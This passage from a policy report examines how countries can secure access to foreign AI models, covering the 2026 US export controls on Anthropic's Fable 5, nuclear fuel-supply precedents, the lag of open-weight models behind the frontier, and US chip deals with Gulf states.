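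Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government did not explain its concern in the letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the danger was. A country that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it whether or not the danger was serious. Even a supplier government acting in good faith will put the safety of its own networks before a promise to foreigners.

The legal basis was also in dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. One, in a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used that rule to cover every foreigner.

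It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Distillation lets users extract the technology through a model's answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a weak reason to treat access as an export, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs even though engineers can take them apart to recover source code. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to block Commerce's order, but Commerce lifted it a week later.

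Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority was at least plausible. If he is right, a Commerce secretary can suspend foreign access by letter, without notice or a public rule. A state negotiating a bargain would therefore want Congress to write the promise of access into export law, because a White House assurance alone would leave that power in place.

### What changed afterwards

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic committed to finding and fixing security risks, helping to set standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised officials earlier access to test its models. It added a filter that more than 99 percent of the time blocks the method Amazon found, but the filter also stops harmless programming requests more often.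 So foreign customers got back a slightly less useful product, on terms they had no part in negotiating.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so a country with weaker ties has little reason to expect better treatment.

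Commercial pressure probably helped end the June controls. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the market values of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. This dependence gives some protection to foreign buyers of a mass-market product such as Fable, but much less to users of Mythos, because a company loses little revenue by denying a specialised model to a few foreign agencies.

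The controls also disrupted American users, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners and had to cut off both. That may change. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and to review who can reach each model. If AI developers build reliable nationality checks, the US government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing American voters or companies, and would have less reason to restore access quickly.

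### How buyers of nuclear fuel coped

Countries with imported reactors have faced the same doubt about promised access since the 1970s. The United States then enriched most of the uranium for power reactors outside the communist bloc. In July 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new long-term enrichment contracts and made some existing ones conditional. It did so because its plants had no spare capacity, not because customers had broken a promise. Doubts about American supply helped create a market for enrichment and reprocessing, the technology the United States most wanted to keep from spreading. Brazil could no longer count on American fuel for its planned reactors, and in 1975 it agreed to buy reactors from West Germany together with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

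India's dispute with the United States was over conditions added after their agreement. In 1963 the United States promised to fuel two reactors at Tarapur for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred nuclear exports to countries that did not allow inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused such inspections and argued that Congress could not rewrite an existing agreement. President Jimmy Carter approved two more fuel shipments in 1980, and the Senate let them go ahead by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The reactors kept running, but only because France was willing to supply them without the condition Congress had added.

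Iran tried to protect itself by becoming a part-owner. In the mid-1970s it acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, lent about $1 billion for its plant, and paid in advance for some of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled Iran's reactor programme, stopped the payments and asked for its money back. It later demanded enriched uranium as well, which France refused to deliver. A settlement in 1991 returned about $1.6 billion and left Iran with its stake but no right to the fuel. Iranian officials have cited the dispute ever since as a reason to enrich at home, though their government had broken off the contracts first.

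The most developed remedy is a fuel bank that the IAEA owns in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, with money from the investor Warren Buffett. Since 2019 the bank has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from it if

- its supply has failed for reasons that are not commercial, and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government
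- it has an agreement for inspections of all its nuclear material
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared material, and the agency's board is not considering a problem with its inspections.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies. The buyer pays the market price in advance and may not enrich the uranium further, but it doesn't have to give up its right to build an enrichment plant.

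No country is known to have drawn on the uranium bank. That may only mean the ordinary market has worked, and a backup supply can be useful even if it is never used. But the bank's rules exclude Iran, the country with the best-known complaint about foreign supply, as long as inspections there are in dispute. The bank also supplies uranium as a chemical compound, so the buyer still needs a company to make it into fuel rods. An AI reserve could fail in the same way if it held chips but no usable model.

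### Several suppliers, and data centres at home

A country could protect itself by buying from several AI companies and keeping its software ready to switch between them, since a supplier gains little by threatening a customer who can leave the same day. This works only if the suppliers answer to different governments. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, so a foreign company that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI could have faced the same obstacle.

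To protect itself against Washington cutting off access, the country would need at least one Chinese or European supplier. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to scrutinise countries that rely heavily on Chinese models, much as they did those that bought Huawei's network equipment. Having more suppliers would also weaken the nonproliferation bargain, because rival suppliers have a reason to drop the demand for restraint, as France did when it dropped the demand for wider inspections at Tarapur.

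A recipient can also protect its access by having the supplier's machines on its soil. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, in a statement published by the Science Media Center and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, argued that Europe should secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres, and back it with credible trade threats. A host government could seize the buildings or switch off their electricity, so a company with billions of dollars of equipment there would lobby hard against a cut-off.

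But the June directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including any who used a server in their own country. The supplier could also encrypt the weights and withhold the key, which would leave the host with chips and no model. The host has more leverage if the same data centre serves American customers, who would also suffer if it closed. The supplier faces new dangers, because weights kept abroad are easier to steal and the host could use seized chips for forbidden training.

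### Escrow and an international reserve

Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold a copy of a program's source code and release it if the seller goes out of business. Model weights could be held in escrow in the same way. The supplier would deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral institution and divide the key among, say, five governments, any three of which could decrypt the copy. A supplier that broke its promise would permanently lose control of the model, a much heavier penalty than losing a customer.

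The drawback of escrow is that the weights might be released when that is most dangerous. In June the administration justified the cut-off by saying that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Releasing the weights in response would have removed the safeguards entirely, and nobody could have recalled the copies. The escrow holder would also be an obvious target for thieves. A safer agreement would cover only a model a year or two old and have the neutral institution run it for the recipients without giving them the weights. The supplier would also have to keep depositing newer models, since an old one soon loses its value.

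Running that model would require a reserve of compute under international control, an AI version of the fuel bank. Buying 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, not counting buildings and electricity. That is about twice what donors gave for the fuel bank. The reserve wouldn't stop a supplier from reneging, but a country that could use it to keep hospitals and tax offices running would be harder to blackmail. Members could rehearse for a cutoff by switching off the commercial service for a day.

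Chips become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium keeps for decades, so donors would have to pay repeatedly to replace the reserve's chips. They could offset some of the cost by renting the machines to poorer members between emergencies. The same 10,000 chips could also reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in little more than a day, so whoever ran or seized the reserve could use it for breakout.

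### Penalties and retaliation

A treaty could penalize a supplier for breaking its promise. Releasing the recipient from its own pledge would be a weak penalty once the recipient can no longer build a frontier model. The supplier could instead deposit money with a third party and forfeit some of it for each day of a cut-off. With a deposit of $10 billion and a penalty of 1 percent a day, the 18 days of controls in June would have cost the United States $1.8 billion. A government that feared a serious cyberattack might be willing to pay that. A much larger penalty might deter a cut-off, but it could also make the government hesitate to withdraw a model that really was dangerous.

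Governments also tend to insist on judging their own security needs. In December 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected the American claim that the trade rules' security exception covered its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States dismissed the rulings and said it would keep the tariffs. A treaty might do better by regulating how a supplier can use the exception. It could require notice and written evidence, limit an emergency order to 30 days, and make the supplier treat partners' citizens like its own. A European Commission spokesman made a similar demand in June, saying that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Equal treatment would also mean that restrictions still caused harm at home, which helped to end the June controls, even after companies could check nationality.

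The last form of protection is the power to retaliate through the supply chain, for example by withholding lithography machines, as Leicht proposes. This protection depends least on the supplier's good faith, because no court or escrow holder has to act first. But it works slowly. A delayed lithography machine might not reduce the supply of chips for a year or more, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to shut out foreigners. The first factories to suffer would include TSMC's in Taiwan, which had no part in the dispute. Washington could respond with tariffs or by casting doubt on its military guarantees, and American companies would look for other suppliers.

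Kenya and Kazakhstan have no comparable threat to make, and would depend on stronger states to treat an attack on their access as an attack on their own. The G7's proposed trusted-partner scheme could provide evidence on whether even rich allies can rely on a written promise. If the United States signed such a promise and then restricted another model, its partners would find out whether they kept access when other foreigners lost it.

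## What freely downloadable models do to the value of the offer

A government that doubts a foreign supplier's promise can run an open-weight model on its own machines without making any pledge. If the free model is nearly as good as the best hosted models, few governments will give up frontier development for access to them. In the acceptance condition, O (what a state can get without a pledge) moves close to A (the value of the promised access). A company can therefore weaken a bargain by publishing its weights, even if it is not a party to that bargain.

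Some governments already fund national models that start from free foreign ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some public money and launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, is built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen.

### How far behind the free models are

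The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In 2026 they have included Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google in the United States and Mistral in France have also published weights.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model only had to beat the older leader in 5 percent of repeated estimates. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

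The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Some of the difference between the tests may arise because testers run the open models through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse.

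A simpler method gives a shorter lag. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched each leading open model's score on another index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a version of GPT released 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, so a substantial gap in ability remained despite the short lag.

For cyberattacks, the main estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July it put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,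 which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind.

Newer estimates are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and a September estimate of about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has widened since the summer. The gap can be much wider on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but was still far behind the leading American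 models.

### Whether China will keep releasing weights

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. Earlier in July, Chinese authorities had discussed new export limits at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

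On 16 October two Chinese ministries published draft export controls. Companies would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the second threshold, and others were likely to do so.

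The draft rules would not necessarily stop open releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that technology already in the public domain is exempt, and that open-source releases may qualify for "automatic authorization". ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish new models before the rules become final. Foreigners could still use a restricted model over a network, but installing it on machines abroad would require a licence. If Beijing applied that rule strictly, foreign users of restricted models would depend on Chinese servers much as Anthropic's customers depend on American ones.

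Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. The comment period for the licensing rules closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as proposals on 3 December. China's commerce ministry calls the controls targeted and limited, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not closing off open models now but is making clear that it can.

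Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models less able to attack computer systems. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

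Companies also have commercial reasons to reconsider publishing weights. Doing so has helped Chinese developers win users and trust while they were behind, but it has cost them revenue. A company that caught up with the leaders would have less reason to give its best model away.

### Chips and months still matter

A free model still needs machines to run on. The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model take up one to two terabytes of memory, depending on how precisely the computer stores each number. One H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs 13 to 25 chips, which would cost about $400,000 to $800,000 at the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues. A ministry could afford that, but a service for millions of people would need many copies running at once, as well as electricity and engineers.

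Running costs also vary widely between open models. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's long network attack test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worst of these models. A country without its own data centres can rent an open model from any company that hosts it and switch hosts if one cuts it off, but many hosts use American chips.

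How much a lag matters depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. An open model four months behind could then handle tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind could handle tasks about 30 percent as long. If the doubling took a year instead, those figures would be about 79 and 67 percent. The shorter tasks may be enough for a tax office. A country competing in research or weapons design may find even a short lag serious, because the leader can use its better model to make the next advance.

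Anton Leicht made this argument in his interview with 80,000 Hours and suggested that the lead might be closer to 12 months. Restrictions like those of June 2026 could lengthen that lead, because developers who are behind learn partly from what the leading developers release.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights also weaken the restraint that the bargain is supposed to secure. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A country could download the model without doing any forbidden training itself, then adapt it with far less computing power than the original training required.

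Downloaded models already have dangerous uses. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. They obtained working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

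If open models keep matching today's frontier within four to seven months, a non-developing state's pledge does very little to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The pledge would still prevent that state from training a better model than those already published. It would do more if developers also stopped publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, but copies already in circulation would remain.

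The same permanence gives recipients some protection from a supplier. If Washington cut off hosted access, a country with a good open model on its own machines would lose only the difference in quality. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, an American company that distributes open models, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its network. An open model could therefore serve as the reserve that an AI fuel bank would need.

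### What a bargain could sell

The offer is worth more when the premium is large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the best hosted model is worth 100 to a country, and the machines to run a downloadable model would cost 40. With a small premium, the downloadable model might be worth 95, or 55 after the cost of the machines. Free access to the hosted model would then be worth 45 more, with 40 coming from the saving on machines and 5 from the better model. With a large premium, the downloadable model might be worth 50, or 10 after costs. Free hosted access would then be worth 90 more, with 50 of that coming from the better model.

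| What the supplier offers | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Worth little beyond what is free | The main attraction, if the promise is believable |
| Compute | The most valuable offer to countries short of chips | Less valuable without access to the best model |
| Service | Installation, maintenance and local adaptation, which rivals can also sell | Support for a model that few others can provide |
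| Security help | Faster repair of flaws that widely available models can find | Early access for defenders before open models catch up |
| Money | Useful for machines, power and staff | Unlikely to replace access to the best model |

If the premium were small, American leverage would come mainly from chips. China is short of computing power, so it can give away weights more easily than it can supply machines to run them. But Chinese weights would give a better starting point to a member that used American chips for forbidden training, so run-only chips would be especially valuable.

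A large premium makes hosted access valuable again, because it gives defenders something they can't download. AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar abilities become widely available. As part of a bargain, a supplier could offer this help to members' hospitals and power companies. But members would have the most reason to doubt the offer when it was most attractive, as in Winter-Levy et al.'s Chokepoint World scenario.

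Current evidence suggests the premium differs by task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming and similar work that drives Anthropic's revenue. The joint test of Kimi K3 points to a larger premium for advanced cyberattacks. This is awkward for a supplier, because some of the abilities that members can't get for free are among the least safe to share.

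### Whether open-weight suppliers must join

A bargain meant only to win allies could leave out the countries that supply open-weight models and sell compute, service and security help. But if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, those countries would have to take part, because a single publisher can give every country what the members have agreed to withhold. China would have to join, since its companies publish the strongest open models. The United States would also have to limit its own developers. The Next Web reports that the US voluntary framework for checking models' cyber risks doesn't yet cover open models. If China and the United States stopped publishing open models but France did not, other countries could use French models for free instead.

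The parties could agree to test models before publication and withhold the weights of those above a set level of danger, while still allowing the release of weaker ones. China's draft controls would give Beijing a way to enforce this, and ChinaTalk thinks companies could not escape them by moving abroad. But China would be giving up a source of foreign influence and would want something in return. The obvious thing to offer is better access to American chips, which would also help China train stronger models.

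Once the rules are final, how Beijing treats the first new model above its thresholds will show whether it is willing to refuse an open release. To measure how much more closed models are worth than open ones, governments could have hospitals, ministries and security agencies do the same work with both, without knowing which is which. Each would then state what it would give up to keep the better model. If only the security agencies would give up much, ordinary model access would be a weak incentive for restraint.

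## Chip deals with the Gulf states and other partners

The US government has traded access to AI chips for promises from other countries since at least 2024. American companies need an export licence to ship advanced chips to the Gulf, so the government can attach conditions to each sale. These deals are the closest existing test of a nonproliferation bargain, because the United States gave other states something scarce that it could have withheld, in return for commitments.

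### The tiered rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on chip exports to the whole world. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and argued that trusted users working under secure conditions could bring large benefits to health care, education and food supply. This is close to the reasoning behind the nuclear treaty, although the bureau did not ask other governments to agree to anything.

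The rule divided countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that could buy chips almost freely and about 120 countries that faced caps. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could not buy the chips at all. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) identifies three aims behind this design: controlling the most powerful systems, promoting American exports, and gaining leverage over states that might otherwise turn to China.

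Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) estimates that a capped country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. The country could double this amount by signing an agreement with the US government. A company in such a country could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. If it met strict security standards, it could also apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips through 2027. The standards covered ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the bureau set this allowance one generation behind what frontier training would need.

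One clause came close to a limit on frontier training. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required certain buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not rent their chips to outsiders for training controlled models without American permission. Controlled models were closed ones whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. But this condition applied to companies, and no state had promised restraint. The country cap alone would not have prevented a training run of that size either, since 50,000 linked H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days at the speed implied by Scher and colleagues' figures.

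The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, so it was never really tested. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited burdens on American companies and harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. The bureau promised to formally repeal and replace the rule.

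### Microsoft's investment in G42

The Biden administration had already helped arrange one deal with the UAE. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about the company's ties to China, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

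Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement, worked out in consultation with both governments, that committed them to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The companies described these commitments publicly but did not publish the full text, so outsiders can't tell exactly which uses of the chips the agreement forbids.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Biden administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had licensed another 60,400. In raw speed, the total is equivalent to about 26,000 of the newer H100s. Microsoft would operate the chips in its own data centres, so an American company would directly control who uses them.

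Even this one deal took the US government months, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out, and officials failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE before Biden left office.

### The UAE and Saudi agreements of May 2025

President Trump announced much larger arrangements during his visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42 leads the project's consortium, which includes American partners. Egan reports that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Early press reports said G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American companies would operate the rest.

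The UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to guard against chips being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

Comparing the UAE's old allowance of 50,000 chips over three years with its new one of 1.5 million over the same period exaggerates the change, because chips sold to approved companies would not have counted towards the old country cap. G42's reported share would come to 300,000 chips over three years, slightly less than the 320,000 it could have sought as an approved company under the old rule. But the old allowance was measured in H100s, and the newer chips are several times faster.

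Saudi Arabia's deal consisted mainly of agreements between companies, which Egan values at more than $80 billion of investment in both directions. The Saudi buyer is Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned to supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

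### Licences and deliveries

Export approvals came more slowly than the announcements. Two months after Trump's visit, the governments were still working out the security measures, according to Egan. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. This was a small fraction of the chip numbers announced in May.

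By late October 2026 the UAE had still not opened the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes that part as almost finished and quotes an executive who says work "never stopped", but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says it is unclear how far the phase has progressed. Everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

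Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video the following month. In response, the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences and duplicate power and cooling. The National notes that large training runs work best when chips are close together. Dispersal would therefore have the unintended effect of making the sites less suitable for frontier development.

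In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed on about 27,000 more chips, which would use 84 megawatts. About 6,000 were due to start arriving before the end of the year. The other 21,000 depend on final agreements and would follow from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts, so Saudi Arabia would host many chips that did not serve Saudi users.

### The exports programme and Pax Silica

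The administration has tried to extend this approach beyond the Gulf. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports programme to promote packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department asked for public comments by 28 November. It published guidance in March 2026.

Foreign countries can buy these packages, but their companies appear to be ineligible to join the consortiums that offer them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The White House announced a separate initiative in February 2026 to include partners' national champions, but Commerce's guidance did not mention it. The programme is essentially a way to sell American technology, and buyers do not have to promise restraint.

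Pax Silica, which the State Department launched on 12 December 2025, covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and networks. Members sign a political declaration to cooperate on these supplies and protect sensitive technology from rival powers. Japan and South Korea contribute chip manufacturing, Australia contributes minerals, and the UAE and Qatar contribute energy and capital. At least three members have pledged money through their sovereign wealth funds. In return, members receive what the State Department calls "concierge" help buying American AI products.

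Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) counts 15 signatories by June. Two of the most important suppliers cooperate without full membership. The Netherlands attended the first summit but has declined to sign despite repeated American requests, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

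### What the partners gave up

The published terms contain many promises about alignment and security but none to refrain from frontier development.

| Arrangement | Main benefit to the partner | Main commitment | Known progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | $1.5 billion and cloud capacity | Remove Huawei equipment and follow American trade and security rules | Microsoft has licences to ship chips to its own UAE sites |
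| UAE campus | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Prevent diversion, limit AI ties with China and invest in American data centres | First 200 megawatts nearly finished, later phases on paper |
| Humain | Hundreds of thousands of chips over five years | Meet security and reporting conditions | 6,000 more chips due to start arriving in late 2026 |
| AI exports programme | Packages of American technology | Buy from American-led consortiums | Guidance published in March |
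| Pax Silica | Help with purchases and a place in supply projects | Cooperate on supplies and protect sensitive technology | 15 signatories by June |

Private assurances and licence conditions could contain an undisclosed limit on training, but the partners' behaviour gives no sign of one. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Humain also built a platform on an open Chinese model. So the commitments to keep Chinese technology out seem to apply mainly to equipment and investment, and to allow Chinese software.

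Washington has obtained some restraint indirectly, by having American companies operate or rent most of the chips. These companies can refuse to train a rival's model on them. But G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at H100 speed, and the newer chips would need less time. If the full deal goes ahead, the UAE will gain the hardware for large training runs without promising not to attempt them.

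### The arguments for and against the deals

Supporters of chip deals think the United States gains more by supplying other countries with chips than by refusing them. Egan argues that American exports can crowd out Chinese technology and draw undecided states closer to the United States. She supports data centres in the Gulf, provided safeguards prevent the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

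In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, expects a country that builds its digital systems on American chips, clouds and models to face switching costs for decades. Those costs would keep the country aligned with the United States, but they would also worsen the hold-up problem if Washington changed the terms. The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to two models also applied to Gulf users, regardless of which chips their governments had bought.

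Building in the UAE also saves American companies time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that, before allowing for the war, a large data centre takes about 22 months to start operating in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In its model, each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. But a long war that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would drop the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries compared.

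Critics worry that chips sold to partners will end up in China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes diversion through third countries as a growing problem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. It may be easier to check for missing chips at very large, well-monitored campuses than among scattered buyers.

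The same two researchers object to moving a strategic industry to states that do not share American interests. They would still sell chips to the Gulf, but would demand more in return, including an end to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. They also doubt that the State and Commerce departments have enough staff to negotiate dozens of deals and judge thousands of licence applications. An overstretched government might give away too much, or block exports because it could not process the applications.

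### Price, enforcement and renegotiation

Washington never asked its partners to give up frontier development, so the chip deals offer little evidence of what a state would want in return for doing so. They do show that wealthy states will pay for access and also accept security conditions. In most proposed bargains the supplier gives away benefits in exchange for restraint, but here the recipients bought the chips and promised to invest in the supplier's economy. They would have been willing to pay less if Washington had also demanded restraint. The UAE, India and Singapore had already objected to a rule that would keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council.

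Licensing gives the supplier a simple way to enforce conditions, because it can release chips in batches and withhold the next batch if the buyer breaks one. Russia and Ukraine similarly matched fuel deliveries to warhead transfers in 1994. The buyer keeps the chips it already has, so withholding works best while the buyer is waiting for newer ones and has no comparable Chinese supplier. There is no public case yet of Washington cutting off a Gulf buyer for a breach, so the threat remains untested.

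The terms have also proved easy to reopen. The UAE objected to its place in the tiered rule, and four months later a new administration that wanted investment made it a more generous offer. Other governments could reasonably conclude that waiting brings a better offer, but also that the next president may withdraw the one they have. The Atlantic Council warns that Pax Silica's members need to see value in it beyond the next three years.

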